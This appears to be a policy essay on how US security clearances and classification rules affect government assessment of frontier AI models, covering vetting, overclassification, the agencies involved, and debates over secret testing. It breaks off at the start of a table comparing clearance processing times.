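# Security Clearances, Classification and Government Assessment of Frontier AI

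## How clearances and classification work, and who assesses AI for the US government

In the United States, classification means marking information as secret, by law or executive order, because its release could harm national security. A security clearance is an official decision that a person may receive such information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Both matter for artificial intelligence because US agencies rely on cleared staff and secret information to assess frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether American or foreign. The rules are meant to protect secrets, but they may also keep useful knowledge from reaching the government, and how often that happens with AI is an open question.

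In 2019, about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, including 1.3 million at the Top Secret level. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) described this as the last count from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Eligibility alone does not give a person access to classified information.

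### One researcher's path to a clearance

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, wants to hire a machine learning researcher to test AI models. She grew up in Shanghai, where her parents still live, and became a US citizen in her thirties. She has student debt and smoked cannabis in graduate school.

People cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. The White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) requires an agency to establish that a person needs classified information before it starts the clearance procedure. Officials call this sponsorship. The rule limits the number of cleared people, but it also means that an AI expert cannot get a clearance unless an agency already knows it needs that expert's knowledge.

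Once the NSA sponsors her, she fills in a long questionnaire covering topics including where she has lived and worked, whom she knows abroad, what she owes and what drugs she has taken. Investigators then check her answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a Pentagon body, handles 95 percent of federal background investigations, with about 2 million investigations a year, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The testimony also reports that initial Top Secret clearances have been taking longer. Some agencies, including the CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the NSA itself, may run all or part of their own investigations.

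Officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. Applicants must first be US citizens under a 1995 executive order on access to classified information, which makes an exception only for limited access by a few foreigners with special expertise. Naturalized citizens and dual nationals are eligible. Since June 2017, clearance holders across the government have been allowed to keep a foreign passport, with limits on its use, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017).

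For everything else, adjudicators use ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which all executive agencies must apply. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The Department of Energy has adopted the same guidelines for deciding who can access its classified matter and nuclear material.

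Her parents in Shanghai raise the hardest issue. Under the foreign influence guideline, contact with a relative abroad counts against an applicant if it creates a heightened risk that someone could exploit, pressure or coerce her. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. They can also consider the risks from professional associates abroad, a foreigner who shares her home, or property in another country. They can weigh the depth and length of her ties to the United States in her favor. The guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin, but they allow adjudicators to consider where an applicant's relatives live.

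The cannabis and the debt are more ordinary problems. Adjudicators ask how often something happened, how recently, how old she was, whether it is likely to recur and whether someone could use it to coerce her. A few episodes years ago should count less against her than a current habit, if she discloses them honestly. Lying about them on the form could lead to a denial, because the guidelines treat deliberate falsification as a significant concern in its own right.

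Officials are supposed to judge the whole person, including favorable facts, but they can refuse a clearance under a single guideline. Under the ODNI directive, "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security," so they can refuse the researcher if they have real doubts about her, without showing that she would leak. None of the 13 guidelines covers how badly the agency needs her skills. Officials can consider that only when they approve someone with an exception despite a failed standard. The directive also gives rejected applicants no right to go to court.

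If the adjudicators approve her at Top Secret, she must still meet two other conditions in the White House order before she can read classified information. She must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and she must have a need to know, meaning an official has determined that she requires that specific information for a government task. Compartmentalization also divides secrets into separate access lists, so even people with high clearances see only some of them. A few senior officials can create special access programs, with tighter controls than the level of secrecy would normally call for. The order requires them to keep the number of these programs to an absolute minimum and the number of people admitted reasonably small. An agency can also mark a document so that no recipient may pass it to another agency without permission.

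The researcher could therefore be testing whether a model finds flaws in software while a colleague in the same building reads reports on how foreign hackers use that model, and neither would have an automatic right to learn what the other knows. The order does require agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions. But someone has to recognize the need first, and it is hard to ask for a report without knowing that it exists.

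### How information becomes secret

Only the president, the vice president and formally designated officials may make the initial decision to classify information, which the rules call original classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that monitors the classification system, counted 1,661 people with this authority in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

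An official can classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level is Confidential if the expected damage is not serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

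AI fits fairly easily into the categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. If the researcher finds that a model can break into the controls of a power grid, an official can classify her result. But the ownership condition excludes much of what companies know. If a developer runs the same test on its own model for its own purposes, no official can classify the finding under this order unless the government comes to control it.

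Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, but they may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that no single item does. An analyst's summary of published Chinese AI papers could therefore, in principle, be classified even though anyone can download the papers.

Most secrecy markings are carried over from earlier documents. Anyone who quotes, paraphrases or summarizes classified material in a new document must keep the original markings, a process called derivative classification. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) gives the example of an employee who condenses four documents at different levels into a one-page briefing for a supervisor. The page takes its markings from the passages the employee used. When no earlier document settles the marking, staff consult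 classification guides, which list what an agency treats as secret. A former derivative classifier said on the Just Security podcast that these guides are hundreds of pages long.

Classification volume is high because documents inherit markings from their sources. For fiscal 2014, agencies reported 46,800 original decisions and 77.5 million derivative ones, or roughly 1,650 derivative decisions for each original one, according to figures relayed by Price (2015) in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*. The figures are old, but the mechanism has not changed. If an official cannot name an earlier date for declassification, the default is ten years, with up to 25 allowed. Even ten years is long for AI, where a leading model can look dated within a year. A document with several sources takes the longest period among them.

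### Why officials mark too much

On paper, the rules favor openness. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one with doubt about the level must choose the lower. In clearance decisions, by contrast, doubt about an applicant leads to denial. Under the White House order, anyone who knowingly, willfully or negligently discloses secrets can face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. On paper, the same sanctions apply to anyone who classifies information in violation of the rules. Classifying information when the rules do not justify it, or at a higher level than they justify, is called overclassification.

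In practice, an official risks more by marking a document too low than too high. A document marked too low can leak, and the leaked copy may carry the official's name and lead to a criminal inquiry. If the marking is too high, a colleague in another agency may never read the document, but nobody investigates that. The higher marking is also easier to choose, because the lower one requires a judgment the official may later have to defend.

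The visible evidence on enforcement fits this account. Under the order, staff must take training that stresses avoiding overclassification, or lose their marking authority. The Information Security Oversight Office examined training at some agencies in fiscal 2024 and found only one that actively removed people from classified systems when their training lapsed. Cleared staff may also challenge a marking they think is wrong. The interagency panel that hears appeals received one from such a challenger that year, and it upheld the NSA's classification. The appeal count excludes challenges that agencies settled internally, so it is only a sign of low pressure on classifiers.

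It is hard to know how much overclassification there is, since outsiders cannot inspect the markings. The most telling recent figure comes from the same panel, which ruled in fiscal 2024 on 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It declassified 20 of them completely and 6 in part. That is a high rate of reversal, but the sample is skewed. Requesters picked the documents, and some, including a set about Laos in 1961, were so old that information once properly secret may have become harmless. The oversight office also found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents it sampled, but this is not a rate of overclassification, since the most common error was a missing list of sources.

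Official sources treat overclassification as a problem, though the numbers are less conclusive. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on secrecy, was still describing how chronic overclassification impedes the rapid sharing of intelligence.

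### Who assesses AI

Several agencies share the work of assessing AI for the US government. An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and a companion memorandum on national security divided up much of that work. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide published that month by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes the result. The NSA has the central role. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, the order's label for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and has tested foreign models, including V4 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the order gave its parent agency only a consulting role. The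 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, helps lead work on the classified benchmark behind that threshold, with the NSA and the Treasury, though it had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year. The Energy Department's laboratories contribute classified facilities and weapons scientists. The intelligence community does most of the work on foreign AI. The Director of National Intelligence sets priorities for collecting and analyzing information about it, and the CIA does part of the analysis.

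These bodies already mix secret and open work. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CAISI has worked with the national laboratories on tests that use classified data to gauge chemical and biological risks. Secrecy is justified in such cases because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon needs an answer key, and publishing the key would cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

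### What counts as a blind spot

An agency can misjudge an AI model for many reasons unrelated to clearances. A blind spot, in the strict sense, exists only when someone knew or could have found out a relevant fact, a secrecy rule or habit kept it out of the assessment, and including it would have changed the result.

Each condition rules out something that people might otherwise blame on secrecy. If a model has an ability that nobody anywhere has managed to draw out, the agencies face ordinary uncertainty. If an analyst never reads an important public paper because the office has three people and no time, the problem is understaffing. If the missing paper only confirms what the analyst already believed, its absence does no damage. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because outsiders cannot read a classified assessment and the insiders who can may not know what was missing. Most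 claims about blind spots in this area will therefore rest on inference, and some will be wrong.

Clearances and classification can create a blind spot in four ways. The most obvious is by excluding experts. The researcher from Shanghai may fail adjudication or take another job while waiting for her clearance, and if nobody with a clearance understands the training method she worked on, the agency will misjudge the models built with it.

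Compartments can also split information among people who all hold clearances. For example, one team might know that a foreign laboratory has obtained many chips, while another knows that the laboratory's engineers have found a way to train models with fewer. If no one combines the two facts, the estimate of what the laboratory can build will be too low.

Analysts may discount open sources, more from habit than because of rules. The 2009 order doesn't require anyone to trust a secret report over a public one, but people who work with secret information all day could come to treat secrecy as a sign of quality. This matters for AI because much of the best evidence is in public papers and models that anyone can download.

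Finally, secret results can go unchecked. When a laboratory publishes a test of an AI model, rivals and skeptics can rerun it and point out problems. Only people on the access list can read a classified test, and if none of them notices that the questions were too easy or the model was badly set up, the mistake goes uncorrected. Oversight also becomes more limited as secrecy increases. For the most sensitive special access programs, an agency head may let only the director of the National Archives office that oversees the White House order, and none of the office's other staff, have access.

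## Four explanations of what governments miss about AI

People disagree about whether secrecy rules keep useful knowledge about AI out of government assessments. Reformers of the clearance system believe that vetting excludes the experts agencies most need. Critics of classification think secrecy does more damage by making people who already have access poor listeners. Some officials and intelligence scholars defend secrecy, arguing that a test of an AI model loses much of its value once rivals can read it. Others think secrecy is mostly irrelevant, and that governments know too little about AI because their pay is low, their legal powers are weak and the science of testing is young.

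Several of these arguments are much older than today's AI models. They come from disputes over the Vietnam War, Cold War files and spy agencies' use of public information, so applying them to AI extends them beyond their original subjects.

### Vetting keeps out the people who know most

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), also published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes the fullest recent case for this view. Based on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, it concludes that the US government could not bring in outside AI specialists quickly enough during a national security emergency, for example if a hostile group used a frontier model to launch cyberattacks.

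They first argue that AI expertise is concentrated in industry. CAISI, the national laboratories and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, all have AI experts, but their teams are small and overextended, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of people on safety and security alone. The institute also points out that AI changes so fast that the people working on the newest systems usually have the most current knowledge. In a slower field, an agency could rely on a good specialist for a decade, but an AI specialist who left industry three years ago may mainly know how companies trained models then.

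Those people must then meet clearance rules before they can do the classified work. The citizenship rule alone excludes many of the AI experts in the United States. Citizens typically wait several months for a Secret clearance, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. The institute adds that standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people, especially in places like Silicon Valley where drug use is more common.

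These obstacles compound, so rules that each look modest could together leave an agency with almost nobody to ask. In a hypothetical case, thirty people in the country have worked on a new way of training models, and twelve of them are not citizens. Six of the others would rather not explain their drug history or their foreign relatives to an investigator. Of the remaining twelve, nine will not wait a year for a clearance decision. The government can then choose among only three people, who may not be the best of the thirty.

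The last step in the argument, that no one inside government can replace outside experts, is the easiest to doubt. Experts without clearances publish papers, and officials can call them. Reformers can answer that an official may be unable to ask an outsider the important question because the question itself is secret. For example, an analyst with a stolen fragment of a foreign laboratory's training code cannot show it to the one engineer who would recognize it. Without that engineer's knowledge, the analyst may not realize that the fragment is important.

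The institute was writing about emergencies, in which days matter. Agencies that routinely assess AI models can start the paperwork early, so delays should hurt them less than permanent bars such as the citizenship rule. The institute also lists clearances as one of four barriers to bringing in experts, and the other three are unrelated to secrecy.

If security vetting is the main problem, the government's mistakes should cluster in the subjects that excluded people know best. Those would include the newest training methods and Chinese AI, because some researchers who grew up in China have worked or studied with the people now building models there. Clearing such researchers should then reduce the mistakes even if every document kept its current classification.

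### Access to secrets spoils judgment

In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg told Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government for the first time, what to expect from the fifteen or twenty special clearances he would soon receive. Ellsberg was a Vietnam War analyst who had worked for the Pentagon and the research organization RAND, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the war. He described the conversation in his book *Secrets*, and Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints the passage.

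Ellsberg said the new information would exhilarate Kissinger at first. Then, for about two weeks, he would feel like a fool for having written and talked about these subjects for years without it. Once he was used to the secret reports, he would start to think of everyone who lacked them as fools. It would take him two or three years to notice how much the reports left out and how often they were wrong.

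In the meantime, he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. When he listened to an outside expert, he would keep asking himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg thought people found this so exhausting that they eventually stopped listening. He had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

The question Ellsberg described is reasonable, because an official who has read a secret report does know something the outsider doesn't, and the outsider's advice might change if he read it too. But ignoring the outsider is easier than checking each time whether the secret would change his advice. The official may therefore come to discount all outside advice, even on matters where the secret has no bearing. An analyst who has read an intercepted message about a laboratory's chip purchases might dismiss an engineer's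 published estimate of how efficiently the laboratory uses its chips, although the message contains nothing about efficiency.

The argument is that insiders know some things outsiders don't but can't easily tell which outside advice those things affect, so they discount nearly all of it. Yet on some subjects, outsiders know more than the secret reports contain.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) criticized the whole secrecy system. Congress set it up in the 1990s under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, and it is usually called the Moynihan Commission. Its twelve members came from both parties and included Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative senators, and John Deutch, who had recently run the CIA, so it was not a group of open-government advocates.

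The commission wanted to weigh the costs and benefits of keeping each secret. It concluded that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall," according to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997). It found that leaks had become almost routine and that even people inside the government did not trust the system. In its view, a federal secret was "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret." If officials stamp too much, readers learn little from the stamp about how important a document is or how carefully to guard it.

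The commission recommended that Congress put the classification system into law. Under the proposal, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported at the time, information would stay secret for only ten years unless an agency certified that it still needed protection. To keep it secret after thirty years, an agency would have to show that release would cause demonstrable harm. Members of the commission who sat in Congress introduced a bill, the Government Secrecy Act. About twenty years later, a witness told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out, according to testimony posted on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records.

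Moynihan's commission was mainly concerned with how the government handles secrets. He went further in his 1998 book, *Secrecy*, where he argued that secrecy adopted in the name of national security had itself endangered the country, according to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The claim that secrets damage the thinking of those who read them comes more from Ellsberg, and from Moynihan writing as a historian, than from the commission.

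In The Cipher Brief's *Separating OSINT from the Secret World Strengthens Both*, Gregory Sims argues that open-source intelligence (OSINT) can now promptly answer many, perhaps most, of the pressing questions policymakers ask. OSINT is intelligence produced from information that anyone may lawfully obtain, and it is unrelated to open-source software. Sims thinks agencies with a deep culture of secrecy lose its main advantages, speed and ease of use, and he supports moving it to its own agency.

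Sims thinks secrets still matter. He distinguishes mysteries, which skilled people can solve with public information, from secrets, which someone has to steal, such as China's plan for invading Taiwan. How well an open Chinese AI model writes code is a mystery in this sense, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it. How the Chinese military intends to use that model is a secret. The critics' case is stronger the more of the government's questions about AI can be answered with public information.

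Critics of the government's new AI tests also worry that outsiders can't check the results. The NSA's director, who decides which models are covered frontier models, also helps develop the secret standard for them. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy, objects that this concentrates authority with no outside validation. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the public can't judge whether the tests are good or even relevant.

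If secrecy spoils judgment, clearing more experts would not help much, because they would go through the stages Ellsberg described. Some of the government's worst mistakes would involve public facts that cleared analysts had read and dismissed. Ellsberg's account also implies, more precisely, that people's judgment should be worst in the first two or three years after they gain access. Ellsberg relied on what he had seen in a few offices during one war, but psychologists have run experiments on whether people trust information more when they believe it is secret.

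### Assessments must be secret to be useful

Jennifer Sims, a former State Department intelligence official who then directed intelligence studies at Georgetown University, defended secrecy at a 2008 government conference on open-source intelligence. *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2008) reports her view that intelligence exists to give policymakers what she called decision advantage, meaning that they know something useful that their competitors do not. In her view, that advantage depends on the insight rather than its source, so even a finding assembled entirely from newspapers can be sensitive. She argued that officials should keep such findings to themselves because "edges disappear if you give them away."

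She also concluded from the same premise that intelligence agencies should not take on work that doesn't need to be secret, and that the government should fund it elsewhere and leave it unclassified. This limits her first conclusion, because her argument justifies secrecy only for findings that give an advantage, and only if someone can say what that advantage is.

Her reasoning fits AI well. Suppose a US agency downloads an open Chinese model and discovers that a certain kind of question makes it reveal what its users have typed. Everything the agency used is public. But if the agency publishes the result, the developer will fix the flaw and the United States will lose any chance to use it. The rule on compilations of public facts could let officials classify the finding.

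The case for keeping AI tests secret is that publishing them could help malicious developers and make the results less reliable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a detailed published test could give malicious actors a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems. A hostile group could run a test of hacking ability, see which tasks its model fails, and keep training until it succeeds. A legitimate developer could also train on the tasks, either deliberately or because they ended up in its training data. Its model's score would then rise faster than the model's ability, and the test would stop being a reliable warning. If the government also announced the score at which it starts to review a model, a developer that wanted to avoid review could aim just below it.

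Secrecy also gives officials time to repair the government's own systems, or to use a model against someone else's, before others learn what it can do. The June 2026 order asks companies to let the government use covered models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. In May, an unnamed US official told reporters that part of the goal was for intelligence agencies to study and exploit such tools before Russia and China knew about them, according to Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a reposted news report. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

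It is less clear whether the White House itself relies on this reasoning. In August 2026 it decided not to publish its framework for how companies submit their models, though the June order does not classify it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." That is close to Jennifer Sims's position, but the official did not say what advantage publication would give away. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) noted that the motive could be security or a wish to avoid outside advice.

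The better-supported example concerns CAISI, which officials told in June to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued in a letter released by his office (2026) that published research helps American companies that build models and tests.

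Rivals could read the same research, so Budd and the defenders of secrecy disagree partly about whether American developers or their foreign competitors gain more from a published evaluation. Secrecy does little to protect an advantage that those competitors can quickly work out for themselves.

In another reply, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the need for secret tests but asks how far the secrecy must extend. She compares AI with export controls, the rules on which goods and technology companies may send abroad. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption product or the performance of a chip, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy thinks officials could do the same for AI by keeping the hacking tasks classified and publishing the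 kinds of ability that trigger a review. Defenders of full secrecy would need to show that publishing even these categories does harm. The June order already lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate, but the more they share, the less secrecy can prevent developers from training to the test.

On this view, the government often knows more about AI than outsiders think, because it publishes little of its best work. If that is right, secret tests should predict how models behave in real use better than public tests do, and scores on public tests should rise without a matching gain in ability. Records declassified later should also show that officials knew more at the time than they disclosed. But the claim can excuse poor work as easily as it defends good work, because outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret assessment until it is declassified.

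### The causes lie elsewhere

Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist at Semafor, responded to the August 2026 uproar over the unpublished framework by doubting that it contained much to conceal. He wrote that people should not fear the government was hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet." He compared AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which could fly but often killed people. Making flying safe took decades of regulation and engineering, and nobody yet fully understands how large language models work or whether people can control them. He also thought that private companies knew far more about AI safety than the government did, but he accepted that secrecy makes sense for offensive hacking.

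He argues that secrecy can't be hiding good answers if nobody has them yet. Hacking tests partly support this. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that by July 2026 models were outgrowing the existing ways of measuring those skills. Anthropic was building a new benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others while federal agencies worked on their classified one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that testing models' cyber capabilities will rarely be straightforward. The government's framework covers only models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Declassification would not correct errors caused by inadequate tests or unclear definitions.

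Some of the answers exist, but companies keep much of the best information to themselves. The Noahpinion guest essay *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that people outside the leading companies poorly understand which changes in data, algorithms and model size drive progress. A Top Secret clearance gives an analyst no right to read a company's training records, and the June order expressly avoids requiring companies to submit their models. Chinese companies have even less reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, a consultant, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

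Staffing is the most practical of these causes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks that keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries competitive with those at private companies would be prohibitively expensive. Federal conflict-of-interest rules also deter candidates. Many AI experts hold stock options or other stakes in their employers, which they might have to give up for a few months of public service, and they could face restrictions on their later work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to share the cost of borrowed staff but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the talent is. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also lists burdensome hiring and uncompetitive pay among the main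 barriers.

The remaining cause is what agencies choose to work on. An intelligence service with no one assigned to foreign AI laboratories will know little about them, whatever its secrecy rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos* calls for sustained intelligence collection on how adversaries develop and use frontier AI, and for a way to turn the findings into early warnings. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI across the military and intelligence agencies (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). In May, officials were still arguing over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should evaluate models.

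On this explanation, secrecy matters only if there is something to know, someone has chosen to look for it, and the government can obtain it and afford to hire people who understand it. If any of these conditions is missing, changing the secrecy rules will achieve little. The explanation is hard to refute because it combines several causes, and at least one of them will be present in almost every failure.

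This explanation implies that universities, investors and unclassified government offices should make the same mistakes as the intelligence agencies at about the same time, because they face many of the same difficulties with money, access and measurement. The surprise over DeepSeek is a natural test, because investors reacted to it in public. If they were just as surprised as the intelligence agencies, critics of secrecy would find it hard to blame secrecy for the surprise.

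### Questions that divide the four

The most useful thing to find out about a particular mistake is who knew the missing fact at the time. If a researcher who had failed vetting or never applied knew it, the clearance reformers have a case. If a cleared analyst had read it in a public paper and dismissed it, the mistake looks much more like what Ellsberg warned about. If a company knew it but declined to share it, that would suggest the limits of voluntary access. If nobody knew it, the science was too young. Sometimes an official may have known all along and said nothing, as defenders of secrecy would expect. A mistake can have more than one of these causes, so it also matters whether removing one would have changed the result.

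The case for secrecy also depends on how long a test stays useful after someone publishes it. If developers quickly train their models to pass a published test, officials have a good reason to hide the tasks, though not necessarily the threshold. If a published test stays informative for years, secrecy has much less benefit, and it still keeps outsiders from finding mistakes the government missed. That loss could be large while the tests are new, because new tests are the most likely to contain errors. Secrecy may therefore be worsening a problem that Albergotti and others attribute to the youth of the science.

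Another question is whether access to secrets changes how people weigh evidence, and for how long. The answer affects the remedy reformers prefer, which is to bring more experts inside. If the change is strong and lasting, some of those experts would become like the officials Ellsberg described. If it is weak, or fades as people learn the limits of secret reports, the experts would keep most of the knowledge they brought with them.

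The reformers' case also depends on how many qualified people would work for the government if there were no vetting rules. If most would still decline because of the salary or because they would have to sell their shares, vetting is not what keeps them out. Otherwise, the case depends on how many people the rules exclude and which rule excludes them.

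## Whom the vetting rules keep out

The citizenship rule probably keeps more leading AI researchers out of classified work than any other vetting rule. The number is hard to estimate because the available counts are based on where researchers were born or studied, not on their citizenship.

The most detailed public study of the barriers is a report on emergency hiring from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its researchers held interviews and compared the government's faster hiring routes on the same five points: whom an agency can hire, how long it takes, who pays, what work the person may do and what conflicts of interest arise.

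The study could not include a count of the experts, however. Its interviews indicated that the government has no complete database of cleared AI security specialists and that agencies often know little about one another's technical staff. Companies are reluctant to describe their own. The study is therefore good evidence of which barriers exist and how they work, but weaker evidence of how many people each one stops. It also covers only US citizens, so it reveals little about noncitizens, whom the rules exclude outright.

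### Researchers who are not citizens

LawAI cites research showing that most people with AI doctorates in the United States are foreign-born and that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI startups. It infers that the people behind the country's lead in AI are largely ineligible to help in a classified emergency. This goes too far, because many foreign-born people have become citizens and can hold clearances.

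MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank on China, came closer to counting the leading researchers in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It sampled researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, 37 percent in the United States, and the remaining quarter elsewhere.

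A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some people who studied in China are now Americans and some graduates of American colleges are foreigners, but it allows a crude estimate. About 63 percent of these researchers took their first degree abroad. If half of that group have since become citizens, the rule excludes roughly 31 percent of the top researchers in the country. If only a fifth have, it excludes about 50 percent. The true share could lie outside that range, but the rule would still matter unless the share were far lower.

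The exclusion also affects some kinds of experts more than others. According to LawAI, many researchers at the companies building frontier models are foreign nationals, as are a significant share of AI doctoral students. Large technology companies often employ a higher proportion of citizens, particularly in security jobs that involve government contracts. Small nonprofits probably do too, partly because they can rarely afford to sponsor visas. An agency that can hire only citizens will therefore find it easier to recruit someone who defends computer networks than someone who trains the newest models, which is roughly the gap reformers expect.

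Apart from the narrow exception for limited access, a noncitizen researcher must become a citizen before she can do secret work, which usually takes at least five years after getting permanent residence. Faster clearance processing would not shorten that wait, during which the government cannot use her expertise on secret work.

### Citizens with family in China

Naturalized citizens can apply, but those with close relatives in China face scrutiny under the foreign influence guideline. Bloomberg's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* (2019) analyzed published decisions on contractors' clearances. Between 2000 and 2009, applicants with ties to China lost 44 percent of their cases, the same rate as applicants with ties to other countries. From 2010 to October 2019, the rate rose to 61 percent for applicants with ties to China and fell to 34 percent for those with ties to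 other countries.

The change is large, and the divergence makes it hard to attribute to general strictness. But the decisions come from cases that applicants contested after officials raised objections, so they overstate the risk for an ordinary applicant. Suppose a hundred citizens with parents in China apply, and officials object to twenty of them. If all twenty contest the objection and lose at the 61 percent rate Bloomberg found, about twelve of the hundred will be refused.

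The mix of cases may also have changed, and US officials grew more worried about Chinese espionage in those years. The higher refusal rate could reflect a real increase in risk, growing suspicion of Chinese Americans, or both. The published decisions can't show which, because nobody learns what the rejected applicants would have done with a clearance.

For AI, the bigger effect may be on people who never apply. A machine learning researcher with a good job and a mother in Shanghai may see little reason to let investigators ask about her mother. She would not appear in any refusal statistics. The government's regular progress reports on vetting include processing times and case numbers, but not refusal rates by country.

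### How long a clearance takes

Every applicant has to wait, including those who are eventually approved. A contractor's employee seeking a first Top Secret clearance now waits an average of 243 days, ClearanceJobs reported from a 2026 presentation by the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Starting the case takes 20 days, investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

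For contractors, officials now take longer to decide a case than investigators take to check the applicant's history. An industry representative had already pointed to rising adjudication times at a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee in which contractors advise the government on industrial security, and asked DCSA to explain the causes.

Investigations have become much faster. The main official source is the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who run vetting reform. Investigations for "high risk" jobs, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, averaged 82 days in April to June 2026. The fastest 90 percent averaged 67 days, down from 157 in July to September 2025.

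The whole process has also sped up. An earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* listed a total of 220 days for high-risk cases in July to September 2025, counting only the fastest 90 percent. Investigation took 168 of those days and adjudication 40. By January to March 2026 the total had fallen to 148 days, and the council projected 146 for the following quarter, against a target of 75. It also warned that DCSA's backlog was growing again, which could slow investigations later in the year.

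People joining an intelligence agency can expect a longer wait. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a page for job applicants, the full process takes nine to twelve months on average, and already having a clearance may not speed it up. The process can start only after a conditional job offer, and some agencies add a polygraph test or a psychological examination. For a researcher who wants to test frontier models at the NSA, which leads the classified testing, this estimate is a better guide than the contractor average.

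### Why the published figures disagree

Official figures for how long a Top Secret clearance takes range from 57 to 243 days, but most of them measure different things.

| Source | Whose cases | Stage | Cases counted | Period | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
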